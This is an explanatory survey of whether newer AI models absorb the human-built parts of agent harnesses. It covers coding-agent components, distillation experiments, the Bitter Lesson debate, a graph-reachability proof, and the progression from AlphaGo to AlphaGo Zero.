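# Whether later AI models absorb the human-built parts of earlier systems

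## What a harness is, and what can happen to its parts

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself it answers one prompt and stops, and it keeps no memory from one call to the next. For longer tasks, such as repairing software, people add prompts, tools, code that manages the model's memory, procedures that search through many candidate answers, and control code that determines when to call the model again. Together, these additions are the harness, or scaffold. A model and its harness make up an agent. The same terms apply to older systems, in which the model is a neural network trained to play a game.

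Many AI milestones are the work of a model inside a harness. In some well-known cases, including the Go program AlphaGo and the systems that solve mathematical olympiad problems, later versions did as well or better without parts that people had built for the earlier version. Forecasters want to know how general this pattern is, because if most harness parts become unnecessary, a result that took a lot of human engineering is an early sign of what models will soon do alone. Such a result is weaker evidence about models if only a few famous systems fit the pattern.

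*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as "everything except the model". Hugging Face's glossary for newcomers, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), reserves "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions that a model works from and "harness" for the code that runs the model, but notes that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for the whole. The distinction matters for building a training pipeline but hardly matters for forecasting. An evaluation harness is a different kind of software, which feeds test tasks to an agent and scores the results.

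### A coding agent and its components

An agent that repairs bugs might receive a user's complaint that a calendar shows the wrong day to people in Tokyo. The control code sends the model the complaint and a note that it may use a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The model can only write a command, such as one that searches the files for the word "timezone", so the control code runs it in the shell and sends back the output. The model then writes another command, and the loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the agent reaches a spending limit.

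A harness can also include a planner and a summarising rule. The planner calls the model once before the work begins to break the job into steps, then gives it the steps one at a time. The summarising rule manages the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. When the window is nearly full, the rule prompts the model for a summary and replaces the older messages with it, which developers call compaction. The shell, the planner and the summarising rule are components, meaning parts of a harness that a developer can remove or change separately.

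Working agents vary widely in how many components they have. Barbaste and colleagues describe mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines of code, a shell as its only tool, and no summarising. Claude Code, by contrast, gives its model 43 tools. The makers of mini-SWE-agent report that it scores in the same range as systems a thousand times its size on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports. The comparison is rough because the systems used different models at different dates, but it shows that a coding agent can work with very few components.

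The three components in the example also do different kinds of work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in March 2026 that every component of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". The assumption behind the planner may well stop being true, since a model can learn to plan. The assumption behind the shell will remain true however good a model becomes, because text has no effect on a computer until some program executes it. The summarising rule is an intermediate case, because a better model may write better summaries and still have a finite context window. Liu (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Parts that make up for a model's weaknesses tend to disappear as models improve, while the need for parts that organise work or manage context does not obviously depend on the model's strength.

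### Bespoke and general harnesses

Developers write a bespoke harness for one task or benchmark, and use a general harness unchanged across many tasks. A typical general harness would consist of a shell, a file system and automatic summarising. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, makes the same distinction by dividing agents into the model, the scaffolding that stays the same everywhere, and the scaffolding designed for a particular environment. Rodionov points out that an agent can depend heavily on its harness without needing that harness to be specific to the task.

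A custom component need not contain a clever idea. Rodionov compared a general agent with one built for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and found that the specialised agent scored higher. Part of its advantage came from how the game was restarted after a loss. The general agent's instructions already explained the restart convention, but when Rodionov had a short script restart the game instead of the model, the general agent closed roughly 34 to 60 percent of the gap.

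The difference matters for forecasting because a bespoke harness requires somebody to study each new task and write code for it. Developers build a general harness once and can then use it on a task that nobody prepared for.

### Scaffolded milestones and native results

A scaffolded milestone is a result that a model reached with a harness that did a substantial part of the work. Liu gives a recent example from algebraic geometry. Mathematicians had already proved a statement known as the Hartshorne conjecture, but OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, with an expert guiding it, failed to find a new proof. The same model inside Pharos, a harness that organises many agents like a research group, found a new proof in 20 hours with no human help. The example shows that a harness can make the difference, but we can't infer how often that happens, because Liu works on these systems and selected the cases.

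A native result is one that a model reached with no harness beyond a stated minimum. Some minimum is necessary because something has to present the task and collect the answer, and in a long task something has to decide what the model sees of its own earlier work. These choices can affect scores more than differences between models do. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with a minimal harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The best score was 99.9 percent with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. Neither harness contains any advice about the games. Anyone who calls either score "the model alone" therefore has to state which minimum they mean.

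### Four fates of a component

When a newer version of a system comes out without some component, or with it, one of four things has usually happened.

Forecasters are most interested in absorption, where a later model learns in training to do what a component used to do, and developers can remove the component without loss. For example, a new model might list its own steps before it edits any code, so that the bug-fixing agent repairs just as many bugs after its developers delete the planner. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately produced absorption. Researchers trained a model to reproduce what it did with a harness attached, and afterwards it performed as well or better without the harness. On a legal task, putting the harness back could interfere by pushing the model towards similar-looking but wrong charges.

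In a bypass, developers drop a component because they have switched to an approach that doesn't need its function. For example, they might delete the planner because the new agent writes fifty complete repairs at once and keeps whichever one passes the tests. This approach works without a plan, even though the model has not learned to plan any better.

Relocation means that the function moves into the training process, into the provider's service, or into a tool that the model runs itself. For example, the developers of the bug-fixing agent delete their summarising rule because the company that hosts the model now summarises long conversations on its own servers. OpenAI's documentation describes a similar service, in which its servers can compact a conversation automatically once it passes a set length and return the result in an encrypted form that people are not meant to read. The developer's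 code gets shorter, but the work still happens where the developer can't see it, and it can be valuable. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the company switched on compaction and the retention of earlier reasoning, without changing the model.

The last possible outcome is persistence, in which a component stays in use across versions because removing it still hurts performance. For example, the developers might try again to delete the planner three models later, find that the agent skips half of what users ask for, and put the planner back.

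Some components do not fit under a single heading. For example, a summarising rule may stay in the code while the summaries improve because the model does. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports this for successive Claude models with an unchanged setup. A harness's overall size is also a poor guide to what happens to its parts. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026) compares three agent harnesses and finds that DeepAgents' developers are removing parts, while Pi's are adding session records and failure recovery, which long unattended runs need however capable the model is. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, expect training to take over more of the short-range behaviour and the harness to keep providing stored state, safety controls and access to the environment.

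### What it takes to show absorption

A missing component is poor evidence of absorption, because it may have been bypassed or relocated instead. Developers may also have accepted a somewhat worse system because it was cheaper or faster. Or the component may never have had any effect. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports removing parts one at a time from a harness around a model with 9 billion parameters. Removing any one of three parts, including a mid-task checkpoint, made no difference beyond noise on the tasks used for development. If a stronger model later manages without that checkpoint, it has absorbed nothing, since the weaker model could also manage without it.

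A good demonstration must use the same problems or equally hard ones, apply the same scoring and limits, and keep the answers out of the later model's training. It must also state a minimum harness that is present in both versions, so that readers can tell what remained after the component was removed. ARC Prize's policy is now to label each ARC-AGI-3 score with which of two harnesses was used, report the two sets of scores separately, and declare any extra tools.

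The third is evidence that removing the component does not hurt performance with the later model, though it did with the earlier one. The natural test is an ablation, in which researchers remove or add one component and hold everything else fixed. Ablations can mislead. For example, a component may look useless on familiar tasks but matter on others. In the same study, a harness for a smaller model included an exit gate, a control on when the agent may finish. Removing it did not lower the score on the development tasks, but lowered it by 0.077 points, on a scale from 0 to 1, on tasks held back for the final test.

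Components also depend on one another. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness for finding and fixing security flaws raised a small model's success rate by 36.1 percentage points. Restoring the original instructions lost 35.5 of those points, and removing the three added tools lost 30.4. Either change alone removed most of the gain, so the instructions and the tools were of little use without each other. Conversely, if two components do the same job, removing either one alone doesn't lower performance, which could lead a developer to conclude wrongly that neither is needed.

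Evidence about real systems comes in four main forms, and few sources supply all three requirements at once.

| Kind of evidence | Comparable task | Stated minimum harness | No cost from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of a system across versions | Often, if the game or contest stays the same | Yes, if the developers describe both versions fully | Rarely, because many things change between versions |
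| Dated series of benchmark scores | Yes, if problems and scoring stay fixed | Only if the organisers fix and publish it | No; a high score without the component leaves open what it would have added |
| Controlled ablation | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the models and tasks in the test |
| Developer's report | Seldom, because the work is private and varied | In part | Sometimes, often on the developer's own judgement |

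Most ablations test one model, or a few models of the same date, so they measure only how much a component helps at that time. Showing absorption requires repeating the test with a stronger model and finding that removing the component no longer hurts performance. Histories and benchmark series cover the years that ablations miss, but they don't separate the effect of a better model from the effects of other changes made in the meantime.

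Developers' reports are useful because they cover long, messy jobs that benchmarks seldom include. In Anthropic's account of a harness for building whole applications, the engineer first cut the harness back drastically, then could neither match the earlier results nor tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. But the evidence was one person's judgment of a handful of finished applications, and a newer model came out partway through.

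### The forecaster's problem

A forecaster who reads about a scaffolded milestone usually has none of this evidence yet, because the result is new and there is no later model to compare. The result fits two expectations. The harness may have drawn out an ability that the next model or two will have alone, in which case the milestone is early by some lag, the time until the first comparable native result. Or the ability may depend on continued human engineering, so that each new task will need its own builders and progress will be only as fast as their work. In that case, the forecaster should apply a discount, counting the milestone as weaker evidence of progress in models. The size of the discount depends on how often components of that kind have disappeared in the past, and how quickly.

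Harnesses change too, so waiting for models to catch up does not settle the matter permanently. Liu expects stronger models to absorb the simpler parts of a harness and also to make more ambitious harnesses possible. Pharos, for example, is a redesign of Danus, an earlier harness that had run on GPT-5.5. Pharos's builders made it specifically for stronger models when a better one became available.

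## Theory and training experiments on replacing a harness

AI researchers debated whether to build human knowledge into their systems long before language models had harnesses. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods that encode human knowledge, and by a large margin. The essay predates language-model agents, so applying it to harnesses takes some care.

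### The bitter lesson as an argument

The essay's reasoning has five premises:

1. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so researchers soon have far more of it than they planned for.
2. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems.
3. Doing so always helps in the short term.
4. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of further progress.
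5. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the methods by which a system can discover things, and leave the discoveries to the system.

The support comes from history. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of chess. About 20 years later, search also succeeded at Go, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with hand-coded knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, but now they train networks on pictures.

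The vision networks learned features that people used to write by hand, which is close to absorption. The 1997 chess program bypassed the knowledge contained in the human-knowledge programs. It never learned that knowledge, but searched so deeply that it could do without it. This difference doesn't matter for forecasting whether a hand-built part will disappear, but it does matter for inferring from the part's disappearance that a model has gained a skill.

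"The Bitter Lesson" also counts search among the methods that win out. A harness that samples a hundred answers and runs tests on each uses computation for search, so the essay gives no reason to expect the sampling and testing to disappear. By the same argument, a planner that breaks every job into the steps a human manager would choose is more likely to disappear, because it builds in "how we think we think".

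### When a learned system overtakes a built-in one

An invented example shows how much depends on the premise about levelling off. Suppose a system with built-in structure has an error rate of 0.10 + 0.30·C^(-0.3), where C is compute. More compute shrinks the second term, but the error rate never falls below 0.10, because the built-in structure does not quite match the world. A learned system starts much worse, with an error rate of 0.9·C^(-0.2), but has no floor.

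| Compute C | Built-in structure | Learned system | Built-in structure without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 0.175 | 0.358 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 0.119 | 0.143 | 0.019 |
| 31,000 | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.013 |
| 100,000 | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.105 | 0.057 | 0.005 |

The learned system wins only when C is above about 31,000. A researcher working at a C of 100 or 10,000 would see the built-in structure perform better in every experiment and would be right to use it.

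Without the floor, the learned system never outperforms the other. The ratio of its error to the other system's is 3·C^0.1, which starts at 3 and grows. When C reaches one million, the learned system makes about twelve times as many errors, although both systems have improved enormously. Cheap computation alone therefore doesn't support the conclusion. The built-in knowledge must also limit the system that contains it, either by capping its performance, as the floor does, or by making it improve more slowly than the learned system.

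The date of the crossing also depends heavily on the height of the floor. Halving the floor to 0.05 raises the compute at the crossing from about 31,000 to about 1.2 million, roughly 40 times as much. If compute grew fourfold a year, that would add more than two and a half years to the lag. So somebody could correctly predict that a component will eventually become a burden and still have very little idea when.

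Sutton gives examples of built-in knowledge that made progress level off, but no way to tell in advance which kinds will. In a harness, this probably varies by component. A rule that every repair must follow the same ten steps will eventually block a better repair, but it is hard to see how a shell would limit a model.

### Brooks's reply, and a test on vision papers

About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that these systems still relied on people's ingenuity, but in a different place. Image labelling, one of the most celebrated successes of deep learning, used convolutional networks, whose designers had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from examples would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. Sutton also mentions this built-in knowledge, listing convolution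 and certain invariances as the only notions that modern vision networks use, but he gives it less importance than Brooks does.

Brooks also describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A human driver would not confuse the two, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had no built-in way to recover an object's real colour from the pixels. Developers could collect more pictures until it learned to, but people would then be supplying the same knowledge by choosing and labelling the pictures, which Brooks calls "sleight of hand". The same goes for designing the network, choosing the training regime and building special chips to run the result, so the human contribution is relocated, in the terms used for harnesses.

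The other objections concern resources. Training sets contained billions of examples, while a person might need only a handful, and only very large companies could pay for the computation. Moore's law was slowing. The computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. These objections were partly forecasts about what would be affordable, and training budgets have kept growing since. A vision laboratory at Brown University (2026) accepts that the bitter lesson has held in its field, but notes that some models of three-dimensional objects learn from fewer than a million examples. If that pattern holds, the kind of data people choose to collect could matter as much as the amount.

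The point that human effort gets relocated has held up better, but it matters less than it first seems to. Unlike a hand-written stop sign detector, one convolutional design can be used for thousands of image tasks. Human work that moves from a custom component into a general training method is still human work, but nobody has to repeat it for the next task, which is most of what a forecaster cares about.

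In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) tried to measure the shift by sampling about 200 papers a year from two decades of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Three language models read each title and abstract and scored it from 0 to 10 on five principles drawn from the essay. Scores for learning over hand-engineering and for scaling with computation rose over the period, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. Scores for search did not rise, and from 2016 to 2021 papers that scored higher on search tended to attract fewer citations when their other scores were equal. But the search score is hard to interpret because the prompt counted gradient descent as search, and nearly every neural network learns by gradient descent.

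The overall score explained less than 5 percent of the variation in citations in most years, and 17 percent at its peak in 2015. No human experts checked the scoring. A more basic limit is that abstracts record what researchers chose to work on. They confirm that vision researchers moved towards learning, which few people doubted, but they can't show whether the older methods had hit a ceiling.

### How distillation works

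Training experiments can test directly whether a model can take over a component's job. Most of them use distillation. In its usual form, a small model learns to imitate a large one. Here the teacher is a model inside a harness, and the student is often the same model without it. A simple version goes like this:

1. Researchers collect tasks, which need not come with correct answers.
2. They run the teacher on each task several times.
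3. They keep the tasks on which the runs mostly agree, since agreement is a rough sign of a correct answer.
4. They throw away the intermediate text and store only the task and the final answer.
5. They fine-tune the model on these pairs, adjusting its weights so that the stored answer becomes more probable when the model sees only the task.
6. They test the student without the harness on tasks it has not seen.

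Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, used this method on Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta. System 2 and System 1 are psychologists' terms for deliberate and automatic thinking. The researchers tried four techniques. Rephrase and Respond has the model restate a question before answering it. System 2 Attention has it rewrite the question to remove misleading or irrelevant material. Branch-Solve-Merge, which is for judging other models' answers, has the model list criteria and score an answer on each one, and the scores are averaged. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before answering.

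| Technique and task | Direct answer (%) | With the technique (%) | After distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| System 2 Attention, questions with misleading hints | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, agreement with human judges | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
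| Chain-of-thought, school mathematics problems | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

The most striking success is the distilled judge, which agreed with people more often than the full procedure did and wrote four tokens (short pieces of text) per judgment, compared with more than 2,000 for the procedure.

More than half of the improvement to 98 percent on last letters came from practice on the task. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way but without rephrasing, it reached 69.5 percent. Any distillation result without a control like this one could overstate how much the student learned from the harness.

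Distillation failed for only one technique, chain-of-thought. Training on 7,461 pairs of problems and answers did not improve the student model. The training data may have been the cause, since it left out the intermediate steps and about 43 percent of the answers were wrong. Another possible cause is that the model couldn't do several steps of arithmetic before writing its first word, whatever data it was trained on.

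### Removing the reasoning a little at a time

Later experiments suggest that how a model is taught matters. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the task is to decide whether an odd number of 16 particular bits, out of 30, are ones. The natural method combines the 16 bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and gets the answer after four rounds. A small model with four layers first learned to write out every intermediate result. The researchers then blanked out half of the remaining steps at a time. The model's error jumped at each stage but soon fell back, and by the end it answered correctly every time with no written steps. Each layer had learned to look at the two results it needed to combine.

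Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved that a simplified one-layer model first learns this kind of task from written steps, and then learns to do it directly as the steps are removed. Learning the task from the data alone is computationally hard, so the model needs the steps during training but not afterwards. In experiments on simple state-tracking machines, however, they found that performance on inputs unlike the training data got steadily worse as the model took over more of the steps.

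All three studies require more of the model than replacing a harness does, because the model must answer without writing any reasoning. A harness that prompts the model to think step by step becomes unnecessary once the model does so unprompted, even if it still writes every step. The 7.1 percent result in mathematics therefore does not show that such a prompt is still needed.

### Distilling whole harnesses

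By 2026 researchers were distilling larger harnesses into newer models. *Training with Harnesses* started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The student, the model being trained, writes its own answer without help. A frozen copy of the original model, given the harness's working, then assigns a probability to each word of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. After training, the student did at least as well without the harness as with it.

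On a task of predicting criminal charges, the original model scored 55.3, the model with a harness that looked up similar cases scored 60.2, and the student without the harness scored 69.5. On classifying chemical reactions, the scores were 30.1, 79.0 and 90.8. But ordinary reinforcement learning without a harness reached 90.0 on the chemistry task, so the harness accounts for very little of that gain. The evidence for the harness is stronger on the legal task, where reinforcement learning reached only 62.4. In the mathematics experiments, the planning step had access to a reference solution during training, so the student learned from a harness with more information than the one it later replaced.

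Late in training, the legal student also cited an earlier case as evidence in 97.5 percent of a sample of its reasoning, although the prompt supplied none. With the other training methods, the figure was 5 percent or less. According to *Training with Harnesses*, the student had learned the form of the harness's reasoning but not the contents of its case library. A lawyer would still want real cases, which have to come from a database, and the paper rules out distilling real-time access to outside information.

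Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, went further and distilled complete harnesses, including their tools, rules and stored advice, into a student model, Qwen3.5-9B. The student itself always used a minimal harness with one tool for running shell commands. For each of three kinds of task, an automated process wrote a specialised harness and improved it over three rounds. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then used that harness as a reviewer's handbook. It either approved each step the student proposed or made the smallest correction the handbook called for, and the student trained on the corrected transcripts.

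With the minimal harness alone, the original model succeeded on 23.3 percent of tasks on average. Adding the specialised harnesses raised this to 41.7 percent, and the trained students reached 44.3 percent without them. The students beat the specialised harnesses on spreadsheets and on a set of simulated phone and web applications. They did worse on a chemistry task, working out which ingredients could make a given product, where the student scored 30 percent and the harness 38 percent. The spreadsheet and application harnesses mostly contained procedures, such as inspecting a file before changing it and checking it afterwards. The chemistry harness also contained knowledge about reactions and code for testing molecules, which Ye and colleagues found harder to transfer.

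The 44.3 percent comes from three separately trained students, one for each kind of task. A single model trained on all three kinds averaged 35.8 percent, well above its starting score but below the specialised harnesses. The 35.8 percent is arguably more relevant, because the practical appeal of absorption is that one model can replace many harnesses.

The control experiments show how easily distillation can fail. On the chemistry task, the untrained model scored 12 percent, and training it on the strong model's own attempts left the score unchanged. Training it on transcripts of the strong model using the specialised harness lowered the score to 3 percent, largely because the student kept calling tools it no longer had. Giving the reviewer the handbook produced a score of 30 percent, while giving it the correct answers instead produced only 15. A company that adds its agents' transcripts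 to the next training run therefore can't assume that the next model will need less of a harness.

A stronger model did not always benefit from these harnesses. Ye and colleagues attached the same harnesses, developed around the small model, to GPT-5.6 Sol without training it. On the simulated applications, where the small model had gained 21 points, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.4 percent without a harness and about 2 points lower with one. On chemistry it still gained 16 points. This fits the difference between procedure and knowledge, although GPT-5.6 Sol had little room to improve on the simulated applications.

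### Search that same-size students did not learn

The harnesses in these experiments mostly steer a model towards good habits. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, studied search harnesses, which call a model repeatedly and track what it has tried. They built tiny two-layer models from scratch, with 0.68 million parameters, so that they could control everything the models had seen.

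One task was to write a string of 64 brackets of four kinds in which every bracket closes in the right order, so that ([]) is allowed and ([)] is not. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid. Each task had a familiar and an unfamiliar version. The unfamiliar strings reversed the frequencies of the four brackets, and the unfamiliar puzzles tended to need longer solutions.

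The first harness backtracks. After the model proposes a step, a checker estimates the chance that the model could still finish correctly. If the step lowers that chance from 0.8 to 0.2, the harness takes it back with probability 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. The second harness, used only for Sokoban, is a version of A*, a classic search method. It keeps a list of positions and always explores the one with the lowest sum of moves made and distance left between box and target. From there, it considers only the two next moves the model rates most likely.

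Gai and colleagues wrote out these searches as text, dead ends included, and trained student models of the same size to produce the whole record by themselves. Students trained from scratch did worse than the original model without any harness, and those that started from the original model stayed close to its level. The A* harness solved 99 percent of the familiar puzzles and 98 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Training on twenty times as many records barely helped the students, and neither longer training nor a different mix of puzzles closed the gap.

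The comparison was somewhat uneven for one version of the backtracking harness, in which the checker estimated the chance of success by having the model try to finish the puzzle. The researchers used 1,000 attempts per estimate when they measured the harness, but only one when they generated the training records. The student was therefore copying a much noisier harness than the one it had to match. The A* results don't have this problem, and they show the same gap.

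Larger students performed better. With the backtracking harness, the largest students outperformed their teacher on both tasks. With A*, the gap between student and teacher shrank from 0.65 to 0.13 as the students grew, but no student matched the teacher.

A simpler harness was also easier to learn. When a checker finds a mistake, this harness deletes the last four brackets and lets the model try again. Gai and colleagues count this as a case in which a same-size student matched its teacher on familiar strings, but in their detailed figures the best student scored 97.0 percent, compared with 94.7 for the original model and 99.6 for the harness with a perfect checker. On unfamiliar strings, the best student scored 68.0 percent and the harness 87.3. Some code also had to stay in place to carry out the student's deletion commands.

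Longer reasoning closed the gap in a third task, arithmetic with remainders after division by 11. A problem such as (3 + 4) × 5 becomes 7 × 5 and then 2, because 35 leaves a remainder of 2. The test problems had 20 such steps, and the researchers trained models to write out anywhere from the first few steps to all of them. With a harness that proposed 16 candidates for each step and checked them against the right answer, accuracy stayed high however many steps a model had learned to write. Without the harness, models that had learned to write only a few steps did badly. Accuracy rose sharply between 18 and 19 written steps, and from 19 onwards the model alone did as well as it did with the harness.

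The last experiment used competition mathematics problems and an ordinary language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with its long-reasoning mode switched off. The harness was a tree of calls. At the bottom, the model solved the problem several times independently, and at each higher level it read a few solutions and wrote a new one. The original model solved about 31 percent of the test problems. The largest tree, with 85 calls per problem, reached 43.6 percent, while students that learned to write out a whole tree in one go levelled off near 36 percent. Training more of the same model's parameters raised the students' score by about two points, and a student with 4 billion parameters passed the teacher.

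A 4-billion-parameter model is better at mathematics than the smaller one to begin with, so its success doesn't prove that it learned to run the tree internally. How it succeeded hardly matters for forecasting, because a model a little over twice the size did alone what the smaller one needed 85 calls to do.

A harness's records can also be too long to train on. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write olympiad proofs, did not clearly improve with trees of five to seven calls. A 40-call tree helped, but its transcript was about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the model's context limit and too long for a student model to be trained to copy in one piece. Methods that store only final answers, or correct one step at a time, avoid this problem.

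### The graph-reachability proof

Gai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a student may be unable to reproduce a search harness. On a map of one-way streets, it is easy to look up whether a street runs directly from one junction to another, but finding out whether any route connects a starting junction to a destination means combining many such lookups.

A harness can do the combining by keeping a list of the junctions it has reached. It queries the model for streets that lead from those junctions to new ones, adds the new junctions to the list, and repeats until it finds no more. The model only has to do lookups, at most N² of them for a map with N junctions, or a million for 1,000 junctions.

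The student has to process the whole map and answer by itself. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, passes its input through the same number of layers however large the map is. Earlier theoretical work showed that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a network can only solve problems in a class called TC0. Circuits can solve these problems in a fixed number of parallel steps, using a reasonable number of simple parts, some of which output the majority value of their inputs.

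Route-finding belongs to another class, NL, which is roughly the problems a machine can solve with very little memory if it always guesses correctly. A simple circuit can translate any other NL problem into a question about routes, so if TC0 circuits could solve route-finding, they could solve every problem in NL. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no student of this kind can answer correctly for every map.

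The proof still holds if the student reasons briefly, using a chain of reasoning whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's size. For an input of a million bits, that could mean 20 symbols. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, there are only about a million possible chains, and a circuit can check them all in parallel to see whether any is valid and ends in "yes". This adds only two rounds, so the student is still in TC0.

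### What the proof leaves open

With 1,000 symbols instead of 20, there would be 2^1000 possible chains, too many to check in parallel, so the proof no longer applies. A student with enough room can write down the junctions it has reached and work through them as the harness does. Today's reasoning models routinely write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the limit doesn't apply to them for inputs of ordinary size.

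The theorem also doesn't rule out larger models, because it covers only a fixed number of layers as the maps grow. Widening the layers doesn't help in the long run, but adding layers does. Each round of computation can join two known routes into one twice as long, so the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the map's size. Earlier work showed that transformers whose depth grows this way can solve the problem. For maps up to any given size, some finite model is therefore deep enough. The theorem also applies only to getting every map right, and a model could fail on a few contrived maps and still be useful.

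For similar reasons, the proof does not fully explain the experiments. A five-by-five Sokoban grid has a limited number of positions, and the students that failed could write out search records much longer than 20 symbols. They may have failed because imitating finished transcripts is a poor way to learn search, rather than because a network of that size couldn't represent it. Gai and colleagues extensively varied the amount and mix of data but always trained by plain imitation. Ye and colleagues saw no improvement on chemistry with that method until they switched to step-by-step correction.

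The two studies otherwise seem to conflict, since Ye and colleagues trained students to surpass their harnesses without making them any larger. Their students, however, could work over many turns and run commands in a shell. A model with a shell can write a dozen lines of code to search a large map and then read the result, instead of finding the route internally or in its written reasoning. In that case, the model's own program replaces the purpose-built search harness, but the model still needs the shell to run it.

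## Game-playing programs from AlphaGo to MuZero

Board games make it unusually easy to trace what happens to human-built parts, because the rules stay the same for decades, new programs can play against old ones, and developers have often published what each version contained. Between 2015 and 2019, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind produced AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Each program after the first dropped something that people had built into its predecessor, but all four kept a tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations before choosing a move.

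### What people built into AlphaGo

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program has to be selective about which moves it examines. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) combines a search with two neural networks. The policy network suggests promising moves, and the value network estimates who will win from a given position.

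AlphaGo contained a lot of human work. Its policy network learned from 160,000 human games to predict expert moves. The network's input had 48 layers of information, including how many stones each move would capture and whether it would start a successful ladder, a forced chase that can run across the board. Hand-chosen patterns guided the rollouts, in which the program played a position out to the end with fast, rough moves to see who won. Because Go stays the same when the board is rotated or reflected, the developers also turned each training position into eight. The search used the rules of Go to work out the board after each move it considered.

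In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games, although he won two of five faster informal ones. It ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips (GPUs). In March 2016 a stronger version running on 48 of Google's own AI chips (TPUs) beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

Silver and colleagues also measured how much the components contributed, using the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four. On a single machine, the full program rated 2,890, compared with 2,177 without rollouts and 2,416 without the value network. The policy network alone, playing the move it rated most probable without any search, rated 1,517. The hand-made inputs mattered less: when a policy network given only the stones and the recent moves replaced the standard one, AlphaGo won 34 percent of its games, which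 corresponds to a loss of about 115 points.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017, two years after the Fan Hui match. It had no human games, no hand-made tactical inputs and no rollouts. A single network, which started with random weights, both suggested moves and predicted the winner. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it learned by playing against itself:

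1. Before each move, the search runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that is new to the search, which the network then evaluates.
2. The simulations favour moves that have led to good positions so far. They also give a bonus to moves that the network thinks likely and the search has seldom tried.
3. The share of simulations that each move received becomes the search's recommendation. The program plays a move on that basis and continues to the end of the game.
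4. Training changes the network so that its suggestions move closer to the search's recommendations, and its predicted result moves closer to the real one.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games.

Training reduces (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the predicted result and z is the actual result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. For each move, p is the probability from the network and π is the probability from the search.

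Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The search finds that the second move leads to better positions, and runs 400, 1,120 and 80 simulations on the three. The targets are then 25, 70 and 5 percent. The sum over moves adds 1.09 to the loss, and would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network matched the targets. If the network had predicted 0.2 for the game's outcome and the player won, the squared error would add 0.64.

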